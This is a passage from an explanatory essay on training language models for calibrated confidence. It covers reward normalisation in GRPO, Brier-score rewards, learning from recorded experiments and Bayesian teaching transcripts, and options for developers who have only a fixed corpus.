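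Suppose a model makes two forecasts, 88% and 92%, for an event with a true chance of 70%. If the event happens, the 92% forecast has the better Brier score by 0.008. If it doesn't, the 88% forecast is better by 0.072. On average, the lower forecast is better by 0.3 × 0.072 − 0.7 × 0.008 = 0.016, so training should push the model's confidence down. But dividing by the spread of the two scores makes both differences the same size. The higher forecast is then better seven times out of ten and worse by the same amount the other three times, so training pushes confidence up towards 100%.

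In *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025), Michael Bereket and Jure Leskovec used synthetic data and the results of biological experiments to show that GRPO made models overconfident about uncertain outcomes. Removing the step that divides rewards by their standard deviation fixed the problem. Turtel and colleagues also left out this step, and Damani and colleagues followed them. A proper scoring rule can therefore still produce an overconfident model if the training procedure rescales the rewards.

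### Does it have to be reinforcement learning?

Many of these methods use reinforcement learning, but the scoring rule doesn't require it. If a model assigns probabilities to a fixed list of options and the developer knows which option is correct, the developer can calculate the Brier score directly and adjust all the probabilities at once, as pretraining does with log loss.

Reinforcement learning becomes useful when only the option the model chose can be graded. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the software company Softplan, gives the example of sending a court document to one department of a legal office. The outcome shows whether that department was the right one, but not which department should have received the document if it wasn't.

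A simple reward can still produce calibrated probabilities in this case. The model chooses option *a* at random, using its own probabilities, and receives *c* − *p*, where *c* is 1 if the choice was right and 0 if not, and *p* is the probability the model had given it. In the standard method, each choice changes the parameters in proportion to the reward times the slope of ln *p*. Since *p* times the slope of ln *p* is the slope of *p*, the average change is

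Σ *pₐ* (*cₐ* − *pₐ*) ∇ln *pₐ* = Σ (*cₐ* − *pₐ*) ∇*pₐ* = −½ ∇ Σ (*pₐ* − *cₐ*)²

where the sum is over the options and ∇ marks the slope with respect to the parameters. The last sum is the Brier score over all the options. On average, training on the chosen option alone therefore moves the model in the direction that lowers the full Brier score, at half the rate. Antunes and colleagues credit this observation to the developer of an open-source version of a commercial training method.

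In the earlier example, where answer A is right 60% of the time and B 40%, a right-or-wrong reward trains the model to always choose A. Suppose the reward is *c* − *p* instead, and the model gives A a probability of 80%. Its average reward is then 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 when it chooses A and 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 when it chooses B, so training moves probability towards B. At 60% and 40%, the average reward is zero for both answers, so on average training leaves the probabilities unchanged.

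This works only if training treats the *p* in the reward as a fixed number, as the standard method does. A model that could also raise its reward by making its own *p* smaller would settle at 55% for A instead of 60%.

Sampling also makes learning slower and noisier. The model tries an option with a 1% probability about once in a hundred attempts, whereas training on a known answer corrects the probability of every option each time. Antunes and colleagues knew the right answers in their training data, so they used scoring rules directly.

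Even when a developer knows the right answer, a model that reasons at length has to make attempts, and someone has to grade them. Calculating the model's probability of reaching the answer without sampling would require adding up the probabilities of every possible line of reasoning. But the developer can still teach confidence by ordinary supervised training on the grades. Damani and colleagues trained a separate judge this way, and within the training subject it was nearly as well calibrated as RLCR.

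RLCR had lower calibration error than the judge outside the training subject in both experiments. Damani and colleagues suggest three possible reasons: the model writes about its doubts before giving a number, its confidence and its answers draw on the same internal information, and it has to keep adjusting its confidence as its accuracy improves. The last would also avoid the problem of stored grades going out of date. Their experiments show that writing about doubts helps, but don't separate the effects of the other two.

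Grading a model on the acts it chooses has another weakness when the model can decline to answer. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. When they later told it to answer every question and state its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, not much better than the ordinary model's 0.37, partly because it had never practised stating a confidence. They also point out that once a model learns to decline hard questions, it may stop attempting them. It then gets no evidence about whether the answers it withheld were right.

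## Could a fixed corpus carry the lessons of interaction?

Ordinary text contains a lot of feedback, but it is feedback on other people's answers. Programmers post code that failed, with the error message and the eventual fix. Scientists publish their experiments and the results, and forecasting websites keep old predictions next to the outcomes. A model that reads this text might learn some of what those people learned by acting, without acting itself.

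### Learning to experiment by reading about experiments

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues tested this idea with recorded games. Each game has five variables, A to E, some of which influence others, and the pattern of influence changes from game to game. The player first gets five turns to experiment. On each turn, it sets one variable to a high or low value and sees what happens to the rest. After the five turns, it has to make a given variable as large as possible.

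An expert program played the recorded games. It set each variable once, used the results to work out which variables influenced others, and then made the best move. A network learned to predict the expert's moves and made no moves of its own during this training.

In the recordings, D never influenced E, directly or indirectly. The researchers then had the network play new games in which the best way to raise E was to set D, or to set something that acted through D. The network scored close to the maximum. Its moves matched the best ones more closely than they matched several simpler rules, such as repeating the experiment that had produced the highest value of E. So it had learned to use experimental results in a way that worked on a pattern it had never seen in the recordings.

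Imitation works here, unlike in the prize-and-frog game, because the expert has no hidden knowledge. The expert starts each game without knowing the pattern of influence and discovers it through experiments that appear in the record. Once the network has copied those experiments in a new game, it has the information the expert would have had.

The network still has to do the experiments. It did much worse when the researchers removed the five experimental turns or let it only watch the variables change by themselves. It also needed a lot of variety in its training. The original recordings covered 1,277 patterns of influence. With 428, the network did less well on new patterns, and with 195 it did poorly.

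Written explanations helped in a harder game. The player sees objects that differ in colour, shape and texture, and earns a reward for picking one that is unique in a particular property, but isn't told which property. It can test a property by using a magic wand to change, say, one object's colour, and then picking that object. During training, the network also had to predict short explanations of the results, such as that shape was the hidden property and the object it picked was the only square. Networks trained without the explanations learned less readily and did worse on new games.

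In another version, the rewarded object in the recordings was unique in all three properties, so the moves and rewards couldn't show which property mattered. Networks trained to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations supplied information missing from the recorded actions. This matters for language models because people often explain their mistakes when they write about them.

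Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. The prompt contained four example games in which the hidden property was always one of two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla then played a game in which a third property was the hidden one. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The test was fairly easy in other ways, because Chinchilla only had to choose among listed moves and the researchers had picked the best of ten candidate prompts.

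None of these experiments measured confidence, but finding out how reliable you are is also an experiment, in which you answer some questions, check the answers and count how many were right. A model could plausibly learn that procedure from text and use it if it had a search engine to check against. It would still have to carry out the checks to learn its own accuracy.

### Learning from a reasoner who is often wrong

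A learner also needs to know how much to change its mind when new evidence arrives. According to *Everything Is Prediction*, ordinary language models only partly pass tests of whether they update their predictions by Bayes' rule. For example, their predictions can depend on the order of the examples in a prompt.

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) tried to teach this skill with transcripts. In their task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, which differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user with hidden preferences reveals the right flight after each recommendation. After five rounds, a good assistant should have a fair idea of what the user likes.

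With 624 possible users, a program can apply Bayes' rule exactly, starting with all of them equally likely and updating those probabilities after each choice. It picks the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, and no assistant could be expected to do better. Human participants improved from 39% to 47%. Gemma 2 9B, an open chatbot model, stayed at 37%, barely above the 33% it would get by guessing. In a follow-up test, models trained only to predict text did no better.

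The researchers then fine-tuned three models on two kinds of transcript. In one, the assistant already knew the user's preferences and always recommended the right flight. In the other, the assistant was the Bayesian program, whose recommendations were often wrong in the early rounds. The table shows how often the models were right after five rounds, including on two tasks that weren't in the transcripts.

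| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | Taught only right answers | Taught by the Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, flights | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B, flights | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, flights | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B, hotels | 41% | 56% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, hotels | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, online shopping | 54% | 61% | 73% |
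| Llama 3 8B, online shopping | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, online shopping | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Training on the program's guesses worked better than training on the right answers in every case, though for Qwen on shopping the difference was small. Models trained on the guesses were also more accurate when asked directly about a user's preferences, such as how much the user cared about price on a scale of 1 to 5.

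Knowledge mismatch can explain much of this. The assistant that always recommends the right flight has information the model lacks, while the program uses only what the transcript shows about the user. In theory, the model would learn the same thing from enough transcripts of right answers. Suppose that, given the evidence so far, Flight 2 has a 60% chance of being the user's choice. The all-knowing assistant will recommend it in 60% of such cases, and training with log loss should eventually lead the model to give that recommendation a 60% probability. But each transcript shows only one outcome, so the model needs many similar cases to learn the proportion. The program recommends Flight 2 in every such case, so its transcripts provide a much less noisy training signal.

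That advantage has a drawback for calibration, because a model that imitated the program perfectly would give Flight 2 a probability of 100%, although Flight 2 is the right choice only 60% of the time. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the same models and found that both kinds of fine-tuning left them more decisive than the program. Of the two Gemma versions, the one taught by the program still matched the program more closely. It chose the program's top flight 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one taught right answers, and its uncertainty correlated more strongly with the program's (0.61 compared with 0.30).

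Some of that correlation may come from the imitator's uncertainty about the program rather than about the user. When two flights are nearly tied, an imperfect imitator can't predict which one the program would pick, so it splits its probability between them. A developer who wants calibrated probabilities could avoid the problem by including the program's probabilities in the transcripts along with its recommendations.

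Tsvilodub and colleagues also used probes to estimate what each model had inferred about the user. The model taught right answers had inferred more about the user's preferences than its recommendations reflected, while the model taught by the program used nearly all of what it had inferred. This resembles the finding that chatbots contain more information about when to abstain than their answers show.

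The program generated its transcripts without any information about Gemma, Llama or Qwen, yet the transcripts helped all three. This makes them fully static text, unlike "I don't know" labels, which fit only the model whose answers produced them. But the transcripts can't teach a model how far to trust its own memory. In the flight task, all the evidence is on the page, so the program and the model have the same information. When someone asks for a person's birthday, the evidence is whatever the model has stored, and an ideal reasoner can't demonstrate the right amount of doubt without knowing what that is.

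### The case for experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect records of human behaviour to become much less important in training. They think that AI systems will soon use up most of the human data that can still improve them, and that human data, by definition, doesn't contain new discoveries. Their example is AlphaProof, a theorem-proving program that began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. They argue that an agent's data must keep improving as the agent does, so any fixed procedure for producing synthetic data will soon fall behind.

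Silver and Sutton also argue that a model trained on human reasoning inherits its errors. A model trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on the ideas of 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each of these stages by making predictions and seeing some of them fail. Silver and Sutton write that without such tests, a model will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

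Much of this concerns superhuman abilities, which calibration doesn't require. The argument about inherited errors does apply, because log loss rewards a model for reproducing the mistakes in its training text. A model trained on text from 1700 could predict that text with perfect calibration and still assign near-certainty to false claims. Text from several centuries would help a little, because it records how often confident experts turned out to be wrong. A model could reasonably lower its overall confidence in today's theories, but it wouldn't learn which ones to doubt.

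A model's errors change as it learns, so a record of them goes out of date. The argument that data must keep up with the learner therefore also applies to calibration, where it may be the most important one.

Silver and Sutton distinguish human feedback that predicts a result from feedback that reports one. An expert who reads a cake recipe and judges it good is predicting, while someone who eats the cake and describes it is reporting. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from reported results. A rater who prefers an answer because it sounds sure is giving the predictive kind of feedback, which can teach a model overconfidence. Checking the answer against what happened gives the kind they want.

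One reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepts much of the original paper's picture of future agents but argues strongly that no one knows how to make them follow human commands or care about human welfare. This objection concerns the agents' goals and leaves open how well calibrated they would be.

Sutton has since gone further. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that synthetic data is "a big mistake". But the flight transcripts are synthetic, and training on them taught a skill that carried over to shopping for real products. The claim is therefore too broad if it covers lessons in weighing evidence, although one narrow task is weak evidence about training agents in general.

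Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), psychologists who study children, make a different objection in *Imitation versus Innovation*. They describe language models as cultural technologies, which pass on what people already know and are very good at imitation. After comparing models with children on designing new tools and discovering new causal relationships, they concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of language and images to do what a child can. The title of the published version contrasts "transmission" with "truth". A child who hears that a switch works the fan can pass this on, but has to flip the switch to find out whether it's true. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, also cites young children as evidence that intelligence involves far more than language.

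The contrast describes the pretraining loss well, since predicting text rewards transmission whether or not the text is true. But text can also transmit methods of finding out the truth, as the recorded experiments show. A model that has learned from reading how to test a switch still needs access to the switch. Lampinen and colleagues likewise expect models with some interactive training to learn more robust strategies than models without it, and they note that active learning is often more effective in people and animals too.

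The models that Yiu and colleagues tested are now several generations old, but even if newer chatbots succeed on such tasks, that wouldn't show that a fixed corpus is enough. Developers have also trained most newer chatbots on the models' own graded attempts, so the success might come from that feedback.

### What other people's grades leave out

Suppose a corpus contains thousands of quiz transcripts in which contestants answer questions, often wrongly, and a host tells them whether they are right. A model that learns to predict the host's verdicts is learning to judge whether an answer is correct, and log loss should make those judgments calibrated. A natural next step would be to apply the same skill to the model's own answers.

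The result could be badly overconfident. Say the model's favourite answer is right on 60 questions out of 100, and so is a typical contestant's. Assume that their errors are unrelated and that each question has ten equally tempting wrong answers. The contestant will give the model's favourite answer on about 38 of the 100 questions:

- on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of questions, because both are right
- on 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.6% of questions, because both make the same mistake

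So when a contestant gives the answer the model favours, it's right 36 times out of 37.6, or about 96% of the time. The model learns to assign such answers a 96% probability of being correct, which is perfectly calibrated for contestants. But when the model judges its own answers, all of them are ones it favours, and only 60% are right.

The contestant's agreement was evidence because the contestant had reached the answer separately. Counting the model's agreement with itself as evidence is another case of self-delusion. The gap would be smaller if the model and the contestants tended to make the same mistakes, since a contestant's agreement would then be weaker evidence.

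Adding more transcripts wouldn't fix this, because they would all contain contestants' answers. Someone has to mark the model's own answers, which a corpus finished before the model existed can't contain.

Recent web text includes many reports of chatbots inventing references or miscounting letters, so a new model trained on it can learn that language models often make these errors. But the new model may be much better than its predecessors at counting letters and no better at citing real references. Similarly, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experts had read that people are overconfident, and they overcorrected.

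A corpus can teach a model how to weigh evidence, which questions people find hard and where experts hedge. Because models often struggle with the same questions as people, this will help a model rank its answers by how likely they are to be correct, but it won't reliably teach it how often it is right.

Base models are often calibrated because pretraining scores their predictions. But this scoring corrects only the probabilities a model assigns to other people's words, not its statements about its own reliability.

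### Options for someone with only a corpus

The simplest choice is to leave the model unchanged and estimate its confidence from repeated samples. This needs no grades, but it does need a base model, questions with short answers, and a way to group answers by meaning. It also takes a lot of computation, because small samples give noisy estimates. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer's share of ten samples will be 50% or less, or 90% or more, about three times in ten. With 50 samples, an error that large almost never happens.

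This option has the best evidence for calibration without grades, because Nakkiran and colleagues found that it worked for nearly all the base models they tested when the models answered directly. Later training often harms calibration, so a developer who wants a chatbot could keep the base model and use it to supply the confidence estimates.

The developer could also train the model to state these shares itself. Hager and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, without using the correct answers. The model's stated confidence still became a better guide to which answers were right, but it improved less than when they adjusted the shares first.

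Training a model on its own text can also make its probabilities more consistent with each other. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, pretrained T5 models on specially designed synthetic text, then trained them further on text the models had generated. The models' degrees of belief gradually became coherent, meaning that they obeyed the rules of probability and logic. But coherence is a much weaker property than calibration. A model that gives Sydney a 90% chance of being the capital of Australia, and all other cities 10% between them, is coherent even though the capital is Canberra.

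A second option is to add scored forecasts and corrected errors to the corpus. Each forecast record should contain the evidence the forecaster had, the stated probability and the outcome, in that order. The outcomes are the most valuable part. When a model predicts whether the next line will report rain, log loss measures how well it forecasts the weather, because the reported outcome matches what happened.

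After training, the developer would have to use the probability the model gives to the outcome rather than ask it to write a forecast. A model trained on the rain forecasts for Niamey, some of which were much too high, could learn to give "it rained" a lower probability than those forecasts did. But if someone asked it to write a forecast, it would imitate the weather centre and repeat the error.

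The evidence for this choice is mostly indirect. The flight transcripts show that a model can learn from a fallible reasoner, but that reasoner was ideal and its evidence was complete. Real forecasters leave out much of what they know, which brings back the mismatch. Tsui's fine-tuning examples of corrected errors made a Llama model correct itself more often, but he didn't test whether its confidence became better calibrated.

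The third option is to test the model once and train it on the results, for example by using "I don't know" as the target answer for each question it got wrong. Of the options, this one has the best evidence for producing cautious answers. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, it cut wrong answers by more than half while removing far fewer right ones. The method requires an answer key, and the model must be graded again if it changes much afterwards.

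Someone with only a corpus can still make an answer key by holding back some of the documents before training. They can turn the held-back passages into questions, have the trained model answer them, and compare its answers with the text. The key will repeat any errors in those documents, so it can't correct mistakes that the whole corpus shares. But some of the held-back facts, such as the birthdays of obscure people, will appear nowhere else in the corpus. Since these facts are missing from the training documents, the model's failures on them show what kinds of questions it should learn to decline.
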